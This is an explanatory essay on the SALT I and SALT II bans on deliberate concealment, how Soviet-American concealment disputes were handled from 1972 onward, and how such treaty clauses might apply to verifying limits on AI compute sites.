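# Arms control bans on deliberate concealment and their application to AI facilities

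## How arms limits are checked from a distance, and what an AI compute site is

An arms control agreement limits how many weapons of a given kind each party may hold, and verification means checking that the other party keeps to the limit. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, one capping their long-range nuclear missiles and the other their defences against such missiles. Together the agreements are called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. Neither government let the other's inspectors in, so each counted the other's weapons from outside, mostly with satellites. This works only if the weapons are left where an observer can see them, so both governments also promised not to hide them on purpose. Some researchers now want a similar promise for artificial intelligence, because the most powerful AI systems are developed in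 large buildings full of specialised chips, and those buildings are also visible from outside.

### Why Moscow refused inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspection from the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy, which had to be working before the United States gave up its weapons. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed banning the weapons first and then discussing how to check the ban. In *The politics of verification* (1985), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described the Soviet Union as sincere in its view that checking military activity without disarmament was "tantamount to espionage". A Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the Western approach to arguing about mothballs for a bearskin while the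 bear was still in the woods.

The objection had a sound military basis, because the Soviet Union was the weaker side. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side's aircraft could photograph the other's territory freely. SIPRI found that the United States already had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked good information on where to aim them, which free overflight would have supplied. Two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), gave the same reason in *Verification*, writing that better targeting data, added to a large American lead in warheads, would have made a disarming first strike possible.

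In the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so Washington wanted to visit the sites of unexplained tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the usual American figure as 20 visits a year, a sample of one in five unidentified events on Soviet soil. Moscow offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and hinted at two or three again a year later. The Americans came down to between eight and ten, and President Kennedy would have considered six or even five. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground testing legal.

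Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments trying to plant spies. He also wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Inspectors could therefore do damage by finding out where the weapons were and how few there were.

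Both the Americans and the Soviets sometimes argued in bad faith. President Nixon told his SALT negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, who led the American team, later wrote in a passage quoted by SIPRI that Nixon must have known Moscow was very unlikely to accept. When a senator suggested that Americans might not want communists in their defence plants either, the former CIA director William Colby agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not enjoy visits from Soviet colonels. Kokeyev and Androsov called the Soviet refusal of inspections understandable until the two arsenals drew level around 1970 and "an anachronism" afterwards.

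The United States also needed inspections more than the Soviet Union did. It published its defence budgets and debated its weapons in Congress, while the Soviet Union did neither. Soviet inspectors in the United States would therefore have learned little that Moscow could not read in the newspapers.

### Counting launchers from orbit

By the time the Soviet government ruled inspection out of SALT in 1970, many American officials had stopped thinking they needed it. Robert Perry, an analyst at the Rand Corporation, an American defence research institute, described this change in *The Faces of Verification* (1977), which the US government released only in 2025. He wrote that some arms control officials were arguing as early as 1965 that the United States could check limits on missile launchers without visits, and that from July 1968 the US government was privately ready to accept a treaty on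 those terms.

Satellite photographs had changed their minds. The first successful American photographic satellite mission, under a programme called CORONA, flew in August 1960. The satellites dropped exposed film back to Earth in capsules, and days could pass before an analyst saw a picture. The images showed buildings, submarines and aircraft, but not much detail. GAMBIT, from 1963, took close-up photographs of a small number of places that CORONA had found. HEXAGON, from 1971, was meant to combine CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's sharpness. Ground stations, ships and aircraft also recorded telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, which helped analysts work out what the missile could do.

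By 1968, an American intelligence report could state without qualification that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. *Arms control and satellites*, a history in The Space Review drawn from declassified files, treats this kind of confidence as the key to the treaties. To check a limit on the number of missiles, an observer must find the ones a rival has and also be able to say that there are no others, which is harder.

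Arms limits could be checked from a distance because missile silos are large, stay in one place, and take a long time to dig. Kokeyev and Androsov thought that satellites would catch an attempt to build even one in secret. Warheads do the damage, but satellites cannot count them inside a missile. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, points out that the SALT agreements therefore limited launchers, which satellites could see.

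Officers of the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret American agency that ran the satellites, trusted them less than the diplomats did and complained of "patent optimism" in the negotiators' drafts. They were particularly worried about mobile equipment. To look for mobile missile defences among buildings, they would have had to photograph every built-up area twice every six months. In their worst case, this would have required six HEXAGON launches a year instead of four, at an extra cost of $96 million.

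According to Perry, the American position rested on three assumptions: American sensors could produce conclusive evidence of a breach, no Soviet build-up could stay hidden long enough to upset the balance of forces, and Soviet leaders would not seriously try to cheat as long as they believed the first two. He warned that this reasoning would fail if new weapons needed little preparation on the ground, or if the evidence came in small, ambiguous pieces that a democracy would be slow to act on.

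### A phrase nobody defined

The treaties refer to "national technical means of verification" without mentioning satellites. The term covers a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection when it uses them to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. Perry traced the term to "existing means of detection", a phrase from the 1961 test-ban talks, and credited Soviet negotiators with the word "technical". He dated the term's first use in a treaty to 1963. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the 1985 study, dates it to the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which must be right because the 1963 treaty has no verification clause.

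The Soviet government at first objected to satellite reconnaissance, and as late as 1960 Soviet writers called it unlawful. In July 1963 Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in checking a test ban, and that same year the Soviet government dropped its objection without ever explaining why. SIPRI considers the most likely reason to be that the government had come to see how useful such satellites would be to it.

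Neither side wanted to define "national technical means". American officials did not want to describe their more sensitive systems to the Soviets, and an incomplete list might have left the missing items without legal protection. The Soviet Union did not want to recognise the American listening posts in countries along its borders. A vague phrase could also cover sensors not yet invented, but it left unclear which systems were protected. Each side promised non-interference, meaning that it would not attack, jam or blind the other's national technical means, and made a separate promise about concealment. A government that did not regard a listening post as a legitimate means of verification could argue that neither promise applied to that post.

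Secrecy at home was another reason for the euphemism. Kennedy had ordered silence about the satellites because he feared that acknowledging them would tempt the Soviet Union to interfere with them. After SALT I this became awkward, because senators and voters had to trust a treaty that relied mainly on satellites the government did not officially acknowledge. NASA had foreseen this problem and in 1969 proposed a separate, public satellite just for verification, without success. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for disclosure in June 1972, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, turned him down (Richelson, 2007, *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*). That month the CIA director sent intelligence chiefs a memo telling them to maintain the silence, even though the President had just mentioned satellites in an unclassified message to Congress (Helms, 1972,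 *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements*). President Carter publicly acknowledged the satellites on 1 October 1978.

### Inside an AI compute site

Developers build and run AI systems on chips that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia is the leading supplier. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium chips. To compare sites with different hardware, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The measure is rough because it ignores differences in memory and wiring.

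Technicians mount the chips in servers and stack the servers in cabinets called racks. Fast cables connect the servers and racks so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, close to the average use of a hundred American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. A large site therefore needs a substation to supply the power and rows of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors, to remove the heat.

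An AI compute site is a building or campus that holds enough of these chips to matter under an agreement. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI data centres, counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 kilometres apart. In November 2026 the database covered 96 data centres, most of them in the United States. Their computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 with cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The table shows four of the largest data centres, with the last column calculated from the other two.

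| Site | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 850 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | 830 |

The site with the most power ranks third in computing capacity. It uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, which on these figures need about 50% more power for the same work. An observer who measured a site's electricity use without knowing which chips it held could misjudge its capacity by that margin.

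Epoch AI makes these estimates from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how data centres are built. A private group can now do for data centres some of what CORONA did for missile fields. Epoch's task is easier, though, because most of the sites it tracks are in a country that publishes permits, and their owners have had little reason to hide them.

The most demanding job at such a site is a training run. An AI model is, physically, a very long list of numbers. During training the chips feed it text, images or practice tasks, measure how far its output is from what the developers want, and adjust the numbers slightly, over and over, for weeks or months. Suppose a million H100-equivalents work for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. They perform

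10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

A tenth as many chips would need 1,000 days for the same run. This is why developers gather so many chips, and why a rival might care where they are. Once the run ends, the list of numbers fits on a handful of drives, and anyone who holds a copy can use it on other chips elsewhere. The developer can then use the same hardware at the original site to answer customers' questions, and the building looks much the same from above during training and afterward.

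The most obvious weakness in the comparison is that a silo has one use, while an AI compute site can have many. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable method yet shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. This is a strong objection to treaties about what models may do, but a weaker one to limits on the sites themselves, because the number of chips and the power supply are physical quantities. As with nuclear arms, negotiators might have to settle for limiting what they can count.

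Governments have reason to want to know how much computing their rivals have. A state with far more than the others might be the first to build AI systems that break into networks, design weapons or speed up AI research, and the others might not catch up. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the claim that rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

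*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found the nuclear precedent plausible enough to study. In both fields, inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, track items with civilian uses across a whole country, and expect well-funded cheats. It judged states less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI because they ranked its dangers low, but added that this could change. Khrushchev's worry also applies to AI, since a list of a country's compute sites would also be a list of targets. This leaves open whether a rule written for missile silos can govern AI compute sites, and whether states would accept it.

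## What the SALT clauses forbade

The two agreements of May 1972 share an article on verification, about a hundred words long. It is Article V of the Interim Agreement, the five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers, and Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the open-ended agreement on missile defences. The State Department (1972) described the provisions as the same when it submitted both texts to President Nixon that June, and they differ only in the name of the agreement. A recent draft treaty on AI copies the article's ban on concealment, so exactly what the ban covers still matters.

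### Lawful sensors and the promise not to interfere

Paragraph 1 commits each party to use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Neither agreement lists those principles. By 1972 photographic satellites were accepted as lawful, because the Soviet government had dropped its objection to them in 1963. Taking the same photographs from an aircraft inside Soviet airspace was not accepted, and Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. The State Department assured Nixon that the paragraph required no new operating practices from the agencies that ran the American sensors.

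Paragraph 2 prohibited interference only with national technical means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1", so a sensor that broke international law was not protected. The State Department gave interference with a satellite in orbit as its example of what the paragraph prohibited.

The State Department read paragraph 2 as a ban on intentional interference, although the word "deliberate" does not appear in it. Under that reading, a radio transmitter that happened to drown out a listening post would not be a breach, but the two sides could discuss it in the Standing Consultative Commission. This Soviet-American body, set up later in 1972, met in private and let each side raise doubts about the other's compliance.

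### When hiding something was a breach

Paragraph 3 contains the ban on concealment. The Interim Agreement, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints under the title *SALT I*, forbids each party to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by the other side's national technical means. The verification it protects is of "compliance with the provisions" of the agreement itself. Conduct breached the ban only if it met every part of that description, so each part left some concealment permitted.

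"Deliberate" excludes accidents, so a state does not break the agreement if snow or a badly placed crane hides a silo. A cover with an innocent purpose is a harder case. Builders might put up a tent over a silo on purpose, but to keep rain off wet concrete rather than to hide the silo. In the 1972 wording, "deliberate" describes the concealment, so the natural reading is that a state must mean to hide something, though the wording does not specify from whom. A camouflage net that soldiers hang to hide a missile from enemy bombers would therefore seem to count, even if the soldiers do not know about the treaty.

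Intent is also hard to prove from orbit, because a satellite photograph can show a roof but not the records that explain why it was built.

A "concealment measure" is something a state does, so the term does not obviously cover declining to publish a figure or to answer a question about it. It also does not obviously cover the normal operation of a weapon. A missile submarine on patrol stays underwater, where satellites cannot see it, and the article did not require it to surface.

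Because the ban covers only concealment measures "which impede verification," a net that a satellite's sensors can see through breaks no rule, whatever the intention behind it. Impeding is less than preventing, so a measure that only made counting slower or less certain could arguably be a breach. The 1972 texts set no threshold. They also leave unclear whether blocking one sensor is a breach when another can supply the same information. Only the observing side knows how much it can still see, and it prefers not to reveal this.

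The last condition, "compliance with the provisions", narrows the ban most because it ties the ban to the agreement's other limits. The Interim Agreement limited fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, launchers on submarines, and the submarines themselves. It did not limit bombers, warheads, or the weight a missile could carry. Either side could therefore keep its bombers under a roof or scramble most of its missile test data without breaching Article V.

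The same words covered more in the ABM Treaty because that treaty also restricted testing. Neither side could test an air-defence missile "in an ABM mode", which roughly means against an incoming ballistic missile. The other side could check this only by observing the tests. Hiding an air-defence test could therefore breach Article XII of the ABM Treaty but not Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the two governments signed on the same day.

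### The exemption for current practices

The last sentence of paragraph 3 narrows the ban: "This obligation shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices."

The sentence protected ordinary industrial buildings. Factories assemble missiles indoors, and a shipyard may build submarines in a covered hall. Without the exemption, either government could have claimed that the other's roofs were a form of concealment and demanded their removal. The State Department told Nixon that the sentence expressly permitted existing practices to continue.

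The exemption weakened verification less than it might appear, because the limits mostly applied to weapons that had already left the building. In 1972 the negotiators allowed the Soviet Union to go above 740 missile launchers on nuclear-powered submarines only if it scrapped an older launcher for each new one. The scrapping had to start by the day the submarine carrying the 741st launcher began its sea trials. The 1979 treaty applied this approach more generally, counting a submarine's launchers once it began sea trials and most other weapons once they left the assembly plant. Satellites therefore did not need to observe submarines under construction, provided they could observe every finished one.

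This approach does not work for silos, because they stay where they are built. The Interim Agreement barred either side from converting a launcher for light missiles into one for modern heavy missiles, and the two delegations agreed that rebuilding could increase a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 percent. To check this, the other side had to observe the silo during the work. But "conversion" is one of the four exempt activities. A state that already covered its silos while rebuilding them could argue that the exemption let it continue, and the covers would hide the dimensions the other side needed to measure.

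The word "current" was also a problem, because the two governments attached no list of the practices they had in mind and so had no agreed baseline. A satellite archive from before May 1972 would show which sites had covers, but not why. The text does not make clear whether a second hall at a shipyard that had always worked indoors would be a new practice or more of the old one. The 1979 treaty repeats the sentence unchanged, which on a plain reading moved the baseline forward seven years and exempted any practices adopted in between.

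Before signing, the Americans tried to settle how Article V applied to submarines under cover. In a statement of 20 May 1972 headed "Covered Facilities", their delegation stressed that Article V mattered especially for "fitting out or berthing submarines". Fitting out is the work done on a submarine after its launch, and berthing is tying it up in port; neither is among the four exempt activities. The Americans were accepting roofs over submarines under construction but objecting in advance to roofs over submarines afloat. The statement was unilateral, however, so it recorded only the American interpretation of the article.

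### What each side wanted in 1975

The next treaty took most of the decade to negotiate. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a top-secret American paper from the Ford administration, contains the working draft as of 13 November 1975. Brackets mark wording that only one side supported.

The ban itself has no brackets and matches the 1972 version. In August the Americans had proposed different wording for the paragraph. Later that month they indicated that they might accept the Soviet opening sentence if both sides also signed an acceptable statement of its meaning. The two sides then argued over how to define deliberate concealment.

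The Americans wanted a definition that covered "measures associated with testing", which the 1972 text does not mention. They also wanted a new duty for each party to use its "best efforts" to avoid practices that unintentionally impeded verification. This duty would have applied to the tent over wet concrete whatever the builders' motives, although a state that had honestly tried to avoid impeding verification would still have had a defence.

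The Soviet definition was narrower and covered "special measures for hiding or concealing", carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification. The word "special" would have given routine practices further protection beyond the exemption for current ones. One Soviet version also referred only to national technical means operating in accordance with paragraph 1, which would have helped Moscow argue that the ban did not cover the American listening posts near its borders. The draft records proposals but not motives, so the Soviet delegation may have chosen these words for other reasons.

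### What SALT II added

President Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the second treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Article XV of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, usually called SALT II, repeats the three paragraphs of 1972, including the exemption. The new material is in a set of agreed statements and common understandings, which the two leaders also signed.

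The first agreed statement defines deliberate concealment measures as steps a state takes "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification" by national technical means. This is the Soviet sentence from 1975 without "special", "for hiding or concealing", or the reference to paragraph 1. The Americans did not get their "best efforts" duty, but Article XVII lists "unintended impeding of verification" among the subjects the Standing Consultative Commission would consider. A government could complain there about the other side's rain tents, and the other side would have to hear the complaint but would not have to remove the tents.

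The definition also changed the intent required. In 1972, intending to hide a missile was apparently enough. From 1979, a state had to intend to obstruct verification, so a camouflage net meant to protect a missile from bombers might no longer count. But the definition was also broader in one way, because it covered any method of obstruction, not just physical hiding.

**Testing.** A common understanding applies the ban to "measures aimed at concealing the association between ICBMs and launchers during testing". An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, which under the treaty has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Once a state had developed a launcher for ICBMs and tested it with one, SALT II counted every launcher of the same type, except those used only for tests and training. A state that hid which launcher had fired a test missile could therefore have kept all launchers of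 that type out of the count.

**Telemetry.** SALT II limited things that satellites could not photograph, such as a missile's throw-weight, which is the combined weight of its warheads, the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys. It also capped the number of warheads in a test, at ten for the one new type of land-based missile it allowed each side. Telemetry helps analysts check both limits. An analyst who knows the engine's thrust and can read the missile's acceleration can estimate the missile's weight at each moment. The readings also change when the missile releases a warhead, which helps the analyst count warheads.

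The rule on encryption leaves each side "free to use various methods" of sending telemetry during a test, including encryption. But neither side may engage in "deliberate denial" of the information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Encryption is always deliberate, so whether it is allowed depends on whether the loss of the data impedes verification. A state could encrypt readings on the temperature of a guidance computer, but not the readings the other side needed to work out the missile's throw-weight.

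Neither side could apply this test alone. Soviet engineers knew what was in each channel but not which channels the Americans relied on, and the Americans could not tell what an encrypted channel contained. To make a specific complaint, Washington would have had to tell Moscow which readings it used, which would have revealed how good its listening posts were. The START treaty of 1991 replaced the conditional rule with a near-total ban on encrypting this data.

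The last common understanding bans shelters over ICBM silos if they impede verification by national technical means. Moscow had complained about American shelters of this kind. The rule applies "in addition to the obligations provided for in paragraph 3" and omits the word "deliberate", so even a tent put up to keep out rain is a breach if it impedes verification. The exemption for current practices covers only the obligation in paragraph 3, so it does not seem to protect silo shelters.

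This closed the gap over silo conversion, which mattered more in 1979 because the limit on silo size had become more exact. A rebuilt silo could now have up to 32 percent more internal volume than the original. The figure fits the old 15 percent limit on dimensions, since a cylinder made 15 percent wider at the same depth has 1.15² ≈ 1.32 times the volume. Under the new rule a state could make the silo wider, deeper, or both, so an observer had to estimate both measurements while the hole was open.

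Under a further statement, the ban "does not preclude the testing of anti-missile defense penetration aids". These are decoys and similar devices that a missile releases to confuse a defence. They also confuse anyone trying to count warheads in a test, so without this statement they might have qualified as deliberate obstruction.

The two governments never ratified SALT II, and it never entered into force. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter asked the Senate majority leader in January 1980 to delay considering it, and the Senate never voted on it. The treaty's 1979 wording is still the fullest account the two governments gave in this period of what they meant by concealment.

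### Concealment and its neighbours

Several other kinds of conduct make verification harder without being deliberate concealment in the treaties' sense. The table gives a missile example of each.

| Conduct | Missile example | Position under the SALT texts |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Covering a silo to hide how far it has grown | A breach if it is deliberate and impedes verification; in SALT II, a breach whatever the motive |
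| Interference | Dazzling a satellite with a laser as it passes over a missile field | A breach of paragraph 2 |
| General secrecy | Keeping a missile's accuracy out of print | Lawful |
| Deception | Releasing decoy warheads in a flight test | Lawful, under the SALT II statement on penetration aids |
| Mobility | Putting an ICBM on a truck | Outside the concealment ban; SALT II had separate rules |
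| Hardening | Rebuilding a silo with stronger concrete | Lawful, within the limits on silo size |

A state interferes by acting on the other side's sensor, for example with a laser, and conceals by acting on what the sensor observes, for example with a roof. Encryption is a form of concealment, because the state changes its own signal and leaves the other side's listening post alone.

It is least clear whether the clauses covered deception. A row of dummy silos shows an observer something false but hides nothing. The Soviet proposal of 1975 referred to "hiding or concealing", so it would probably have allowed dummies. The 1979 definition could cover them if their purpose was to prevent an accurate count. The special exemption for penetration aids suggests that the negotiators saw this possibility, since test decoys would not otherwise have needed one.

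In the SALT I talks, the United States proposed an explicit ban on mobile ICBM launchers. It withdrew the proposal on 20 May 1972 to conclude the agreement, and announced instead that it would consider deployment "inconsistent with the objectives of that Agreement". If moving a missile had counted as deliberate concealment, Article V would already have forbidden it, and the United States would have needed neither the proposed ban nor the statement. SALT II banned mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs, and an accompanying protocol temporarily barred both sides from deploying any mobile ICBM launcher or test-firing an ICBM from one. Parking a mobile launcher under a camouflage net is a separate act from moving it, and could be concealment if the treaty limited that kind of launcher.

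Hardening a silo to survive a nearby nuclear explosion did not hide it or make it harder to count. Both agreements expressly allowed the parties to modernise their missile forces, and neither gave one side a right to keep the other's silos vulnerable.

### No duty to be open

The SALT I article forbade certain ways of obstructing observation, but it did not oblige either government to explain what the other observed or to disclose what the other could not observe. The State Department's letter of June 1972 lists 1,054 American land-based ICBM launchers and gives the Soviet number as "estimated to be about 1,618". The United States had just agreed to freeze a Soviet force whose size it knew only from its own intelligence, and the Interim Agreement contains no figure for either side's land-based launchers. A party could provide information in the Standing Consultative Commission to clear up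 a doubt, but it was not required to do so.

When the negotiators wanted disclosure, they wrote a separate provision for it. In the 1975 draft, the Americans proposed that the two sides exchange weapon numbers twice a year. In 1979, both governments signed a memorandum listing their forces as of November 1978. The Soviet Union listed 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 submarine missile launchers and 156 heavy bombers. The two governments agreed to update the figures at regular sessions of the Commission.

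Bombers needed another provision because a tanker and a bomber can share the same airframe. The State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), which prints the agreed statements under each article, includes a rule on "functionally related observable differences", visible features that show whether an aircraft can do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The same passage adds that the parties "may take, as appropriate, cooperative measures", which permits but does not require steps that make a state easier to observe.

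The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that American insistence on "legalistic defenses" could be self-defeating if it neglected the political setting of the talks. But some of SALT II's provisions were designed to work without Soviet candour. The treaty counted every ICBM launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile areas, toward its limits on missiles with several separately aimed warheads, whatever the silos held. It did not require either side to open a silo and show the warheads inside.

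## How concealment disputes were handled, 1972 to 1991

The SALT texts banned deliberate concealment without specifying how to prove that a cover was deliberate or who would decide. The two governments took such questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, which could discuss them but had no power to rule. In the 1970s, a government that received complaints about its covers generally removed or reduced the covers. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union kept encrypting data from its missile tests despite repeated complaints, and the Reagan administration publicly accused it of breaking its commitments.

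### A commission without a judge

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and whatever advisers it wanted. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had spent 14 years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space programmes. Robert Buchheim succeeded him in 1977. General G. I. Ustinov led the Soviet side until March 1979. The commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session. Graybeal and Buchheim described the work at a secret hearing in September 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the hearing, with deletions, as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

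The commission had no outside member and no casting vote, and neither side could compel the other to answer. If they disagreed, a complaint could stay open, move to other talks or lapse. The commission could also negotiate procedures, such as the steps for dismantling a missile silo, and these became binding once both governments signed them. Buchheim said this work took up the overwhelming share of the commission's time.

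In *SALT Compliance*, a White House memorandum, Connor (1976) passed on a Defense Department paper that explains how the United States decided whether to complain. Intelligence analysts reported a suspicious activity to a small interagency working group, a senior panel reviewed anything important or disputed, and the President decided whether to raise it with the Soviet Union. Graybeal believed that Soviet replies came from a similarly high level.

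The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal told the senators that this gave neither commissioner a veto over the American government, but he and Buchheim thought privacy made the exchanges franker. Soviet officials objected in January 1975 to leaks in the American press, and in March 1978 to a report on compliance that the State Department had published the month before. According to Buchheim, they would tolerate the word "cheating" inside the commission but strongly disliked Americans "going around the world calling them liars and cheats".

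When Washington raised several matters, Moscow asked about 177 launchers for old Atlas and Titan missiles, which the United States had retired by 1966 and mostly sold or leased. Graybeal thought Moscow did this partly to "keep the scorecard even". The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how much either government worried about cheating.

### American shelters over Minuteman silos

The first dispute over concealment began with a Soviet complaint. Since 1962, the United States had put small shelters over its Minuteman ICBM silos during construction work. Around 1973 it began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres), roughly four times the size of the largest earlier type. Between four and twelve were in use at any time, and each stayed over a silo for ten days to four weeks.

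The Soviets raised the shelters through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the commission in January 1975. They argued that the shelters hid work on the silos and should come down at once. The Americans replied that crews were strengthening the silos and needed steady conditions for welding and for concrete to cure. The 1972 ban covered only deliberate concealment that impeded verification, so the shelters could have hidden the work without violating the ban if their purpose was to protect the welding and concrete.

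In early 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union confirmed that neither should use silo shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said that the smaller shelters still impeded verification. The United States answered that it had always complied and would do no more.

The complaint gained force in November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations. SALT II was to set a separate limit on missiles with several warheads, and Soviet negotiators said they could not tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several. The shelters made the silos harder to tell apart. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters but still maintained that they had never been a deliberate concealment measure.

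Graybeal called this the only "real and legitimate" Soviet complaint. It took six years to settle, and the final concession came in the SALT II talks, where the United States stood to gain a treaty. The commission by itself had only secured a reduction in the size of the shelters.

### Soviet concealment in 1974

American analysts had watched the Soviet Union hide parts of its missile programmes since the 1960s. During 1974 they saw a substantial increase, and Washington raised it at a special session of the commission in January and February 1975. The Defense Department paper that Connor forwarded lists the three examples the Americans gave:

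- concealment at missile test ranges, which they linked to flight tests of a new mobile ICBM
- a cover over equipment at a test range for missile defences
- covers over hull sections of missile submarines under construction

The Americans asked the Soviet side to stop but did not allege a breach. They said none of these measures had prevented them from checking compliance with the 1972 limits, but they worried about what would happen if the practice kept growing.

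The Soviet side replied that none of the examples broke either agreement and that there was no expanding pattern. It added that Soviet yards had always covered submarine hulls and that American yards did the same. This last point was strong because the 1972 texts exempted current construction practices.

In April 1975, American analysts concluded that some of the earlier practices had stopped and that concealment was no longer expanding. The United States closed the matter but said it would keep watching.

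The Heritage Foundation was not satisfied with the State Department's report, which it examined case by case in a 1978 paper on SALT violations. It described canvas covers and planking over submarine yards at Severomorsk, in the far north, and Khabarovsk, in the far east, and asked whether "no expanding pattern" meant that some concealment had continued. The question was fair, because Washington had closed the case on the grounds that concealment had stopped growing, and it could have continued at the same level. But the treaty allowed covers that did not impede verification, even if they looked suspicious.

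It is also hard to show that the complaint caused the change. A different dispute from the same session has clearer timing. The Americans suspected that the radar of a Soviet air-defence missile, the SA-5, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight, which the ABM Treaty could forbid. They raised the issue in February 1975 and did not detect the activity in any missile test after the end of that month. But the Heritage Foundation pointed out that more than a dozen tests had already taken place, perhaps enough for the Soviet engineers to learn what they wanted. The Soviet Union may therefore have stopped because it had finished, rather than because the Americans complained.

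### The net and the mobile missile

The mobile missile in the 1975 complaint was probably the ICBM known in the West as the SS-16, which the Soviet Union was testing at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. In early 1977 American satellites photographed a large net over a silo that Soviet crews were rebuilding at a test range, which Heritage presumed was Plesetsk.

The United States objected that the net could hide an increase in the silo's size, which the Interim Agreement limited. The Soviet Union answered that the agreement did not apply to this work, but later removed the net. According to the State Department's July 1979 report on the disputes, which appears in the Senate volume, the United States also argued that such a cover could reduce "confidence and trust".

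At about the same time, the United States was defending its Minuteman shelters by pointing to their innocent purpose. Moscow had stressed the shelters' effect on verification, and the United States made much the same argument about the Soviet net, which Moscow defended by pointing to its purpose.

Heritage suggested that the net, too, might have come down because the work was done. It also proposed that a state hiding an activity should have to prove the activity is legal. The 1972 texts contain no such rule, and it would have required a government to disclose the work it was hiding.

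SALT II also banned the production, testing and deployment of the SS-16, but this ban was harder to verify because the missile was mobile and needed no silo that could be counted. The White House (1984) called activity at Plesetsk a "probable violation" but said that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous" and that it could not reach a definite conclusion. In *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, a list he put into the Congressional Record, Senator James McClure of Idaho (1984) alleged a secret force of 100 to 200 SS-16s.

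The *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, a paper for the commission's October 1985 session, lists the SS-16 missile among the issues that Washington still had not decided whether to press at that meeting. That December the administration's next compliance report noted that the Soviets had probably removed SS-16 equipment from Plesetsk. If so, American pressure may have helped, or the Soviet army may have been replacing an old missile with a newer one.

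### Encrypted telemetry

In the late 1970s, critics accused the Soviet Union of violating the Interim Agreement by encrypting missile telemetry. The US government did not make that charge. The State Department held that encryption would violate the agreement if it impeded verification of the agreement's limits, and that so far it had not.

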